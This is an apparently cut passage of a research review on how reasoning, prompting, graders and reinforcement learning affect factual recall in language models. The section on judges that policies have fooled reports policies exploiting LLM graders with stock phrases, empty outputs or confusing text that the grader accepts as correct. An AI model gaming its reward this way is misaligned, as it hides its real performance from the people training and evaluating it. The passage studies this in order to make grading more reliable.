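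On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler matched real thinking across the full range of k, but filler came fairly close for single answers. Gekhman and colleagues report that the model's accuracy with real thinking was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, excluding 25 and 39 questions respectively. Filler therefore seems to account for more than half of the gain in single-answer accuracy on both sets. The content of the thinking appears to matter more for answers that the model rarely gives.

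Earlier studies had found no benefit from filler in models not specially trained to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they process filler. A typical question asked for the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 54% to about 72%. Scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question did not help at all, which makes sense if the model uses the extra tokens to work on a question it has already read.

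When the question involved two facts, Brauer and colleagues could read the first fact from the model's activations early in the filler, the second fact later, and their sum just before the answer. They also copied the internal state at the filler positions from one question to another. This made the model much more likely to answer the second question with the first question's answer, so the model uses what it computes at those positions.

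These results support the idea that filler provides useful computation, but they are weaker evidence that it helps with recall. When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact sum wrong, both facts were usually still readable in the filler and only the sum was missing. The extra computation may mostly help the model combine facts it can already retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues' questions rarely involve combining facts, so their experiment tests recall more directly.

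### Related facts

Gekhman and colleagues' second explanation is that the facts a model writes while thinking make the answer easier to recall. They call this factual priming, after the idea in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to remember.

To test it, they had Gemini-2.5-Pro extract the facts from each piece of thinking, leaving out search plans and comments about the question. They then removed facts that only repeated the question, and after that any statement that gave away the answer, such as "Birendra was the 10th king". They ran this last step for both the reference answer and the model's original answer, since either could influence the new attempt.

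Gemini-2.5-Flash then answered again with the remaining list. In one version, thinking was off and the list appeared in the prompt as context. In the other, the list replaced the model's thinking. Each version had a control of similar length without any facts. The first version's control repeated the sentence "There is no factual information in the context."

Both versions did considerably better than their controls. The lists were much shorter than the original thinking but recovered most of its gains in pass@k, and on EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with a list worked as well as full thinking. In the Nepal example, the list of earlier kings had worked, but with the control text the model named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, whom Gekhman and colleagues count as the seventh king.

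The filter kept facts that mentioned the right answer in another context, and a model might pick a name just because it appears in the list. The researchers therefore also tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The benefit was smaller but still well above the control.

Even a list without the answer can narrow the options. If it names nine kings of Nepal, the model can rule them out as the tenth. The control text also differs from the lists in both topic and content, so the experiment doesn't show how closely the facts have to relate to the question. True facts about an unrelated subject would have been a useful extra control. Still, the list helped the model recall Birendra's name, which it had to get from its own weights.

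### False facts along the way

The model writes these facts from memory, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check every fact extracted from about 200,000 thinking traces. They excluded traces that contained no facts or facts the checker could not judge, and compared the rest. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

| Question set | All facts true | At least one false fact |
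|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this gap could reflect difficulty, because a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. They used questions with at least ten attempts that contained a false fact and ten that didn't, and excluded questions the model always or never got right. They plotted the success rate with a false fact against the success rate without one and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean no difference. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, so a gap remained, but it was much smaller than in the table.

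Even this smaller gap is uncertain. With as few as ten attempts per group, the success rates contain a lot of random error. Such error in the rate on the horizontal axis can flatten a fitted line even if false facts make no difference. The average difference within questions would be easier to interpret. The researchers also instructed the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some of the "false" facts may be true but obscure. They checked only 20 of its verdicts by hand, though all 20 were right.

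The comparison also does not show that the false facts cause the wrong answers. A model that confuses two people with the same name may write a false fact and a wrong answer for the same reason. Researchers could test for causation by replacing a true fact in the list with a false one and checking whether the answer changes.

Whatever the cause, false facts are a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues calculated how accurate the model would be if it kept only certain attempts. Keeping those that stated at least one fact would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Also requiring all the facts to be true would raise it to 31.3% and 59.8%, respectively. About two-thirds of the improvement on SimpleQA-Verified comes from requiring at least one fact, a condition that is easy to check.

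Checking whether the facts are true takes a web search, and a system that can search could look up the answer directly. The method is therefore of limited use for answering questions, but it could be useful in training. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for true intermediate facts, so that it doesn't need the search after training.

### Asking a thinking model to think

If writing before answering helps, a model that already thinks first might gain nothing from being asked to think. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to a short prompt that asked only for a final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the phrase on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

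| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8 → 91.5 | 57.0 → 58.1 | 90.4 → 91.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.1 → 61.2 | 30.7 → 32.0 | 80.9 → 80.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 55.1 → 56.1 | 28.0 → 28.7 | 85.8 → 84.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7 → 12.8 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 64.9 → 64.3 |

The phrase improved recall in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 percentage points on average, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt conclude that it helps recall but not mathematics. They suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code has already taught models to reason well about such problems without being asked, but has not taught them to reason as well when recalling facts.

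The results for the three open models fit this account, although only Olmo's drop in mathematics was statistically significant. The results for GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, do not. It improved more in mathematics than on either set of factual questions, by a significant 1.2 points. So the contrast between recall and mathematics may not hold for the best models.

Thinking improved recall much more than asking for it did. When Ma and Hewitt forced the three open models to skip their thinking, recall fell by 6.9 points on average. The small extra gain from the phrase matters mainly because it suggests that the models could recall more by thinking differently, which led Ma and Hewitt to try training them to do so.

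For models without such training, one attempt at step-by-step reasoning may not be enough. Sok and colleagues compared step-by-step reasoning with their first-token hint in the Gemma 3 family. With greedy decoding, a single reasoned answer was much less accurate than an answer given with the hint. With 16 sampled attempts, at least one was correct slightly more often than the hinted answer, for all but the smallest model. Repeated sampling can therefore produce many of the answers that a single attempt misses, but someone still has to identify the correct attempt.

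### Walking down a hierarchy

Zhang and colleagues compared their structured prompts with direct questions on eight pairs of models. Each pair had an instruction-tuned model, which normally answers without thinking at length, and a related reasoning model, which thinks first even when the prompt asks only for the answer. The questions came from three sets. PopQA has open questions about people, places and works, while MedConceptsQA and IPC-Lookup have four-option questions about the meaning of medical and patent codes. Each model answered each question three times, and its most common answer counted. The table shows the average percentage correct across the eight pairs.

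| Question set | Instruction-tuned, direct | Instruction-tuned, structured | Reasoning, direct | Reasoning, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 37.4 | 47.1 | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| IPC-Lookup | 39.5 | 50.7 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| MedConceptsQA | 50.2 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 66.1 |

On average, the structured prompt reduced the gap between the two kinds of model from about 16 points to 2 on medical codes, from 8 to less than 1 on patent codes, and from 7 to 3 on PopQA. The effect varied between pairs of models. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, fell from 23.7 points to 7.5 on medical codes, but the gap between the two Kimi-K2 models on PopQA grew from 7.3 points to 8.6.

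Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instruction-tuned models already have most of the knowledge and lack only a good way to retrieve it. They think reasoning models have learned to move through a hierarchy without being told to. The medical code results fit this view, since the structured prompt made almost no difference to the reasoning models. But on PopQA the prompt raised the reasoning models' accuracy by almost 6 points, so they also had facts that their usual thinking did not retrieve.

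The experiment doesn't show that the hierarchy causes the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for an explanation without specifying any steps, and it helped the instruction-tuned models less than the structured prompt did. However, this prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so if a model followed the format, its explanation could not improve its answer. A fairer comparison would ask for free-form reasoning before the answer.

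The multiple-choice format also makes it hard to tell recall from elimination. In the question about code 57.95, the wrong options were an eye treatment, a joint operation and a heart biopsy. A model that has learned only that category 57 concerns the bladder can still pick the catheter. The patent questions are a better test because their wrong options come from neighbouring parts of the classification. On these questions, the structured prompt raised the instruction-tuned models' average by 11 points, though there were only 94 questions.

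PopQA provides the clearest evidence of better recall, because its questions have no answer options to eliminate and Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 of them. The structured prompt raised the instruction-tuned models' accuracy on PopQA by almost 10 points. It did this by asking the model to recall relevant facts before answering, much as the older prompts did, without any formal hierarchy.

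## How frozen graders turn answers into rewards

Suppose a training set contains the question "Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics?" with the reference answer "Paris". Each time the question comes up, the policy writes several answers and a frozen grader scores them. Yang and colleagues told the policy to reply with a single name or phrase, sampled five answers per question, and went through the training questions eight times. They sampled without discarding unlikely tokens, so rare answers could appear. If the grader marks a right answer as wrong, training makes the policy less likely to give it again.

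### Matching words

The simplest grader is exact match. It lowercases the model's answer and the reference answer, strips punctuation and words like "the", and gives 1 if the results are identical and 0 otherwise. "Paris, France" scores 0 when the reference answer is "Paris", though a human grader would accept it.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer):

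F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

"Paris, France" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

But wrong answers can share words with the reference too. "Paris, Texas" also scores 0.67. If the reference answer for the 10th King of Nepal is "Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev", naming the earlier king "Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah" scores 0.67 because three of the words match. The correct answer "Birendra" scores only 0.33.

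### A model as judge

A language model can compare answers by meaning rather than wording. Yang and colleagues use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, which takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns 1 or 0. The judge doesn't need to have learned the fact itself, because it is given the reference answer.

The judge's instructions include examples about the names of Barack Obama's children. "sasha and malia obama" is correct despite the order and the missing capitals. "Malia" is incorrect because it is incomplete, and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect because of the extra name. Without the rule against extra names, the policy could earn more reward in training by listing every plausible answer, as it could under a grader that only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the response.

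### From rewards to a weight update

GRPO turns the rewards for one question into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group. For answer i with reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, gives the same formula with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

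A right answer gets a much larger advantage when right answers are rare. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and only one is right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38. (Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.) If four of the eight are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If seven are right, each right answer gets only +0.38 and the single wrong one gets −2.65.

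The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer in proportion to the answer's advantage. Two mechanisms keep these changes small. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, an answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved about 20% in the intended direction since the policy generated it. A small penalty also helps keep the policy close to the original model.

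The formula also shows why the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers are all wrong or all right. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. All-wrong groups are common with hard questions. If the policy gives the right answer 1% of the time, only about 5% of groups of five will contain one. Over eight passes, or 40 answers, the chance of at least one right answer rises to 33%, or more if training on other questions has helped.

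### What training achieves with each grader

Yang and colleagues trained three models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, once with exact match as the reward and once with the judge. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after training.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4 | 30.2 | 22.8 |
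| Exact match | 25.1 | 32.1 | 24.2 |
| Judge | 34.1 | 46.4 | 36.9 |

The judge reward added 13 to 16 points, while exact match added 1 to 4. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely exact match gives a reward. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 20% of the time but uses the reference's exact words only 5% of the time. With five samples per group, at least one answer earns a reward in 67% of groups under the judge and 23% under exact match. Exact match also does some harm, because when a group contains one exact answer, training makes right answers that use other words less likely.

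Part of the difference may come from how Yang and colleagues measured accuracy. They used the same judge to assign rewards and grade the test answers, so one of the two policies had already been trained on the grading scheme used in the test.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, also found exact match to be a poor reward, though their 0.8-billion-parameter model could search Wikipedia, so this was not a test of recall. They trained the model three times with each of three rewards: exact match, token F1, and a version of F1 that gave 0.1 to wrong answers in the right format. At the same point in training, exact match had produced the worst model in every run, even when the models were scored by exact match. The averages were 27.1% for exact match and about 30.5% for the other two, up from 9.2% before training.

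Three runs is a small sample, and one of the exact-match runs caught up later. The exact-match models also seem to have scored lower because they left more attempts unfinished, not because their answers were worse. On questions that needed several facts, they failed to finish 22.8% of their attempts, against 12.7% for the F1 models, and an unfinished attempt scores zero. Jayadas and colleagues cite another study, of larger models, in which plain F1 did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving answers. Partial credit therefore doesn't always improve results, and the comparison by Yang and colleagues is more relevant to short factual answers.

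Jayadas and colleagues also show why the reward is a bad measure of progress. In one set of runs, the version that gave a reward of 0.1 for format reached the highest training reward but the lowest peak rate of exact matches.

### An audit of the judge

A policy that trains against a judge might learn to produce outputs the judge accepts without getting more answers right. To check for this, Yang and colleagues had people mark 200 outputs, half from before training and half from after. The judge agreed with them on 92% of the outputs. All 16 disagreements were right answers that the judge had rejected, so it accepted none of the 80 outputs that people marked as wrong.

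Finding no errors in 80 cases is compatible with a true false-acceptance rate of up to about 4%. Only 36 of the 80 came from after training, when any tricks for fooling the judge would appear, and the limit for those alone is 8%. The sample is still large enough to rule out the worst case, in which much of the accuracy gain came from fooling the judge. Accuracy rose by about 11 points on average for the models and question sets in the audit. If even a third of that gain had come from fooling the judge, the chance of finding no example among 100 trained outputs would be about 2%.

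The same audit points to a different problem, which is that the judge may overstate the gain from training. Yang and colleagues mention the pattern only as a sign that trained models write answers that are easier to assess. Before training, people accepted 56 of 100 outputs and the judge accepted 45. After training, people accepted 64 and the judge 59. Accuracy rose 14 points by the judge's count but 8 by the human count. With samples this small, the difference could be luck. If it is real, around two-fifths of the measured gain comes from the policy learning to phrase answers in a way the judge recognizes, which is useful but isn't better recall.

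### Judges that policies have fooled

How much a grader's errors matter depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Suppose a grader accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, at random. The average difference in reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − a − b.

For the audited judge, a is 0 and b is 16 out of 120, or 13%, so J is 0.87. Random errors of this size mostly slow learning down. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared to 75.9% with clean rewards.

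Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase, because the judge accepted it as a correct answer. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge marked as correct. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to confuse the judge by filling its outputs with complicated text, until the researchers added a check on style.

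Judges of the kind Yang and colleagues used can be fooled. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-72B accepted meaningless symbols and stock phrases as correct answers 67% of the time on average in one set of tests. A model of the same family and size made no false acceptances in the audit, but Gupta and Joshi's tests used different prompts and questions.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a likely explanation, which is that a policy can only learn a trick it already produces occasionally. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first adopted the trick with the highest product. Ranking the tricks by the judge's error rate alone identified the first one in only six of those runs. Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy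 beforehand to produce these tricks, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. A policy instructed to reply with one name probably almost never writes them either.

That is reassuring for factual training, but all the exploitation in these experiments happened on hard problems, where a trick is often the only accepted answer in its group. The trick then gets the large advantage that a rare success would get. Questions about facts that a model seldom recalls have the same structure. An audit of ordinary outputs reveals little about this risk unless it separately examines the hardest questions, late in training.

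### Checking the reasoning against a text corpus

The graders described so far score only the final answer, so they don't penalize a false statement in any reasoning the policy writes first, as long as the answer is right. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduced CorVer, a grader that also scores each sentence by counting words in Wikipedia.

For each sentence, a small frozen model picks out a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michigan", "defeated" and "Seton Hall". CorVer drops the relation and counts how often the words of the subject and the object occur near each other in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The sentence's reward depends on the count c:

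- −0.2 if c = 0
- −0.1 if c is 1 to 4
- 0 if c is 5 to 19, or if the sentence has no usable pair
- +0.1 if c is 20 or more

Every token in the sentence receives this reward plus two rewards for the whole response:

token reward = correctness + format + sentence reward.

The correctness reward is +2 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong or missing one, judged by word matching. Fan and colleagues doubled the weight of this reward for one of the models. The format reward is +1 or −1, with a deduction for long responses. CorVer then computes advantages from 16 responses per question, much as ordinary GRPO does, except that each token has its own advantage. Training can therefore make a good sentence more likely and a bad sentence in the same response less likely.

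How often words appear together is a rough guide to truth. When Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were true, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more, so about a fifth of the sentences in the rewarded group were false. In one response about ice hockey, the policy invented a governor of Pennsylvania and lost 0.2. It also gave the wrong date for the deciding game but gained 0.1 for that sentence, because CorVer checked only the pair "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres", whose words often appear together. CorVer also ignores the relation between the paired names, so "Seton Hall defeated Michigan" would earn as much as the true statement, "Michigan defeated Seton Hall".

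The advantage formula can magnify this noise. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong but correctly formatted, their rewards differ only in the small sentence rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to the size of a normal learning signal. The policy would learn nothing from such a group under a plain right-or-wrong reward, but CorVer trains it to mention things that often appear together. This might help it recall facts, or might only make its errors more conventional.

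Fan and colleagues tested the combination with six models on five sets of questions. Accuracy rose in all 30 cases, and the average gain per model ranged from 4.6 to 11.3 points. The table shows how Llama-3.2-3B performed when they left out parts of the reward. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Reward | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
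|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.8 | 36.7 | 18.5 | 2.2 | 36.4 |
| Correctness and format | 59.6 | 39.8 | 20.1 | 2.7 | 40.5 |
| Sentences and format | 59.0 | 40.1 | 21.1 | 2.5 | 39.8 |
| All three | 66.2 | 45.5 | 26.3 | 3.9 | 46.8 |

Each reward alone added only a point or two on TriviaQA, but together they added eight. The trained model may have beaten the untrained one partly because it was more willing to answer, since the prompt allowed "I don't know" and training penalized it. But the model trained only on correctness had the same penalty, so willingness to answer can't easily explain why the model trained with both rewards did better.

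Two results cast doubt on whether the sentence reward works by making sentences truer. Fan and colleagues separately checked the trained model's reasoning with a program that split it into single claims and looked for support in Wikipedia. The share of supported claims rose from 83.7% to 85.0%, a difference well within chance for about 1,600 claims per model. They also tried a stricter version of the reward that gave the bonus only if the relation was present as well. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 66.2% to 61.3%, although a better check on truth should have raised it if the reward worked by making sentences truer.

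Each of these versions was trained only once, so some of the differences between them may be noise. The runs were also short, with the policy generating 4,800 responses in total, compared with about 400,000 for Yang and colleagues' policies on Natural Questions. A plain correctness reward might have closed much of the gap with more training.

CorVer's clearest advantage is its short training time. On two Qwen3 models, it trained in under two hours on one GPU, compared with ten hours for the best rival method, which uses a neural network to check each sentence against evidence.

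### Using the policy's own probabilities

Another way to avoid the wording problem is to do without a grader. In VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced, the policy writes only its reasoning. The training program then appends the reference answer and reads off how probable the policy finds it:

reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning).

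If only one wording counts as correct, this reward equals the average exact-match reward the policy would get over many answers written after the same reasoning, but it is much less noisy. Suppose one line of reasoning gives "Paris" a probability of 2% and another gives it 6%. Under exact match, both would usually score 0 and the policy would learn nothing, but here the second immediately scores higher.

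JEPO, from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses the logarithm of that probability. Going from 1% to 2% then raises the reward as much as going from 50% to 100%, so the reward puts more weight on answers to which the policy gives very low probability.

VeriFree and JEPO both use the policy itself as the scorer, so the scorer changes with every update. The same reasoning can receive a higher reward later simply because the policy has become more confident in the answer. Both methods also train the policy directly to write the reference answer after its reasoning. VeriFree weights this training by the probability of the reference answer given the reasoning, so it has little effect when the reasoning points to a different answer. JEPO gives it full weight regardless, and Zhou and colleagues object that this could teach a model to argue for "7" and then answer "6".

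Training directly on answers is a serious drawback for research on recall. With an ordinary grader, the policy never sees the reference answer and can be rewarded only for something it wrote itself. These methods expose it to the answer to every training question, so success on those questions may be memorization. Tang and colleagues note that JEPO without any reasoning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Testing on new questions avoids the problem, as long as none of them cover the same facts.

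Zhou and colleagues report good results on tests of reasoning, not factual recall. Their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, while it reached 65.9% with a trained judge. The exact wording of an answer still matters, since a policy that strongly prefers "Paris, France" may give "Paris" alone a low probability. Rewards from a frozen answerer use a similar idea but take the measurement from a model that doesn't change.

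### Rewarding "I don't know"

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the policy loses nothing by guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In GRPO, when one of eight answers is right, "I don't know" gets the same advantage of −0.38 as the wrong answers, so training makes it less common.

Guessing partly helps elicitation, because a policy that never guesses will never produce the facts it can recall only occasionally. But it is a problem for anyone who relies on the answers, since the guesses are worded as confidently as known facts.

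*TruthRL* (2025) proposes three levels of reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining only if p is above one half. If one response in a group of two abstains and the other is wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives both the same score, so both advantages are zero. With three levels, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1. As training went on, abstention rose in groups like this and fell in groups that contained both an abstention and a right answer.

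The three-level reward can work against recall, however. In a group with one right answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the advantages are about +2.33, +0.90 and −0.54, so training reinforces both the right answer and the abstention. For a fact that the policy recalls one time in eight, abstaining earns a higher reward on average than answering. The policy may therefore settle on "I don't know" before it recalls the fact often enough for answering to earn more.

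Fan and colleagues saw something like this when they trained models with KnowRL, a 2025 method by Ren and colleagues that aims to keep a model within the limits of its knowledge. In their version, a right answer earned 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1, with a separate reward for supported facts. Leaving that separate reward aside, answering earns more than refusing on average only when the policy has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Qwen3-4B's average score across the five question sets fell from 28.6% before training to 20.8% after 100 steps and 19.1% after 200, by which point it was refusing 66% of all questions.

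Fan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they counted every refusal as an error, which is not how KnowRL's developers measure success. But the developers' own figures, which Fan and colleagues quote, show a similar pattern for another model on SimpleQA. Refusals rose from 21.3% to 37.7% of questions, wrong answers fell from 76.3% to 60.3%, and right answers went from about 2.3% to 2.0%. The model was still right on only about 3% of the questions it attempted.

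## Reinforcement learning on direct answers

The gains of 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions come from a larger experiment, where Yang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can improve recall without any reasoning. Each question asks for a single fact, such as the year the Titanic sank. The model replies with only a name or phrase, so it can't improve its score by working through the question in writing.

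Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained separately on four question sets. The training data included 10,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA.

A policy could also improve its test score by memorizing answers to training questions that ask for the same facts. To prevent this, the researchers looked up the training questions most similar to each test question and had a language model decide whether any of them asked for the same fact. For example, "In what year did the RMS Titanic sink?" and "When did the Titanic go down?" ask for the same fact, so the test question would be removed. The filter removed 8.6% of the test questions from Natural Questions, 4.5% from TriviaQA, 3.6% from PopQA and only six questions from SimpleQA.

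The filter keeps test questions that are closely related to a training question. Its instructions treat "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" and "Which author created the character Hermione Granger?" as different facts, though rewarding a model for answering one could easily help it answer the other. Yang and colleagues don't report how many such pairs remained.

### Results

The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly with greedy decoding, before training and after each of four kinds of training.

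| Question set | Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Rejection fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama | 30.2 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 46.4 |
| | OLMo | 22.8 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 | 36.9 |
| | Qwen | 21.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 | 22.9 | 34.1 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 63.5 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 64.4 | 69.9 |
| | OLMo | 54.9 | 57.7 | 59.6 | 55.6 | 65.9 |
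| | Qwen | 49.4 | 51.8 | 53.7 | 52.4 | 59.9 |
| PopQA | Llama | 23.5 | 29.5 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| | OLMo | 21.1 | 25.7 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 27.5 |
| | Qwen | 17.0 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | Llama | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| | OLMo | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| | Qwen | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Reinforcement learning did best for every model on the first three sets. It added 6 to 11 points on TriviaQA and 5 to 8 on PopQA. The judge's figures may overstate the gains somewhat, because the trained models also phrase their answers more clearly. On SimpleQA it made no real difference. Out of 2,192 questions, Llama got 15 fewer right than before, OLMo 17 more and Qwen 6 fewer.

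Larger models gained just as much. On Natural Questions, training raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 25.2% to 41.9%, the 32-billion one from 27.9% to 42.1% and the 72-billion one from 34.6% to 49.6%. The trained 7-billion-parameter model, at 34.1%, did about as well as the untrained 72-billion one. This doesn't mean they store equally many facts, since the same training raised the larger model's score by 15 points. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate how well an answer should do, scored within two points of GRPO for all three of the smaller models, so the results don't depend on GRPO.

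### What the other training methods lack

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference answer to each training question. The model quickly memorized those answers, but its test accuracy on Natural Questions barely changed.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes one more likely relative to the other. Yang and colleagues paired each reference answer with the wrong answer that the original model gave most often in 16 samples. The pairs stayed the same throughout training, so they did not reflect changes in the model's mistakes.

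Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on its own correct answers. In each round, the current model writes five answers to every question, the judge marks them, and the model trains on one of the correct ones. Questions with no correct answer among the five are left out of that round. Training ran for up to 15 rounds and stopped early if accuracy on a separate set of questions had not improved for five rounds.

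Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's current answers, but it makes wrong answers less likely as well as right ones more likely. Yang and colleagues credit this combination for reinforcement learning's success. But their comparison with rejection fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers, because the two methods also weight questions differently. Rejection fine-tuning trains on one right answer per question whether the model got one of five right or all five, so much of the training goes to facts the model already recalls. GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all five answers are right, and it gives a lone success a large weight. Rejection fine-tuning with extra weight on rare successes would be a fairer comparison.

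PopQA is an exception to the poor results of supervised fine-tuning. On that dataset, its gain was about three-quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning for Llama and OLMo, and nearly equal to it for Qwen. The claim that supervised fine-tuning fails to generalize is therefore true of only some question sets.

In other conditions, supervised fine-tuning can make recall worse. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut exact-match accuracy on a set of TriviaQA questions from 63.1% to 43.8%, while accuracy on multiple-choice versions barely changed. The model still ranked the first token of the right answer highest about as often as before. The facts apparently stayed in the weights while the model became worse at stating them, though exact match would also mark a correct answer wrong if only its wording had changed.

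### Voting and step-by-step reasoning

An option that takes fewer resources than training is to leave the weights unchanged and use more computation on each question. Yang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from each model without reinforcement learning and took the most common one, which was right only slightly more often than the greedy answer. Raising the number of sampled answers from 8 to 64 made no meaningful difference.

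Voting can't help when the model prefers a wrong answer. If it gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2025) also found that voting added little, although pass@k, the share of questions with at least one right answer among k samples, kept rising. The hard part is identifying the right sample. With 1,024 samples per question, Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one right answer to 81.2% of TriviaQA questions, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so for 81.4%.

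Step-by-step reasoning helped more than voting, though not for every model and question set, and it helped much less than reinforcement learning. The comparison used three ordinary instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't show how training on direct answers would compare with the longer reasoning of a model trained to reason before answering.

### Which wrong answers the training corrects

To see what training had changed, Yang and colleagues took the test questions that each original model got wrong with greedy decoding and drew 128 samples for each question from that model. They then grouped the questions by how often the right answer appeared in the samples and checked how many in each group the trained model answered correctly.

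On Natural Questions, training corrected about 84% of the errors for which the right answer had appeared at least 65 times. Greedy decoding can miss such an answer, even though it makes up more than half the samples, if the right answers are split between wordings such as "Beatles" and "The Beatles", so that a wrong answer has the most probable first token.

When the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, training corrected about 52% of the errors. A single sample from the original model would have been right only 7–13% of the time on these questions. They were test questions, so the policy had never received a reward for answering them, and whatever it learned from the training questions must carry over to other facts.

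Training also corrected 6–13% of the errors for which the right answer had never appeared in 128 samples. Some of those answers probably had a small chance of appearing. But an answer with a chance much above 2% per sample would be unlikely to be missed 128 times, so luck in the original sampling can't account for all of these corrections. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training brought out deeply suppressed facts.

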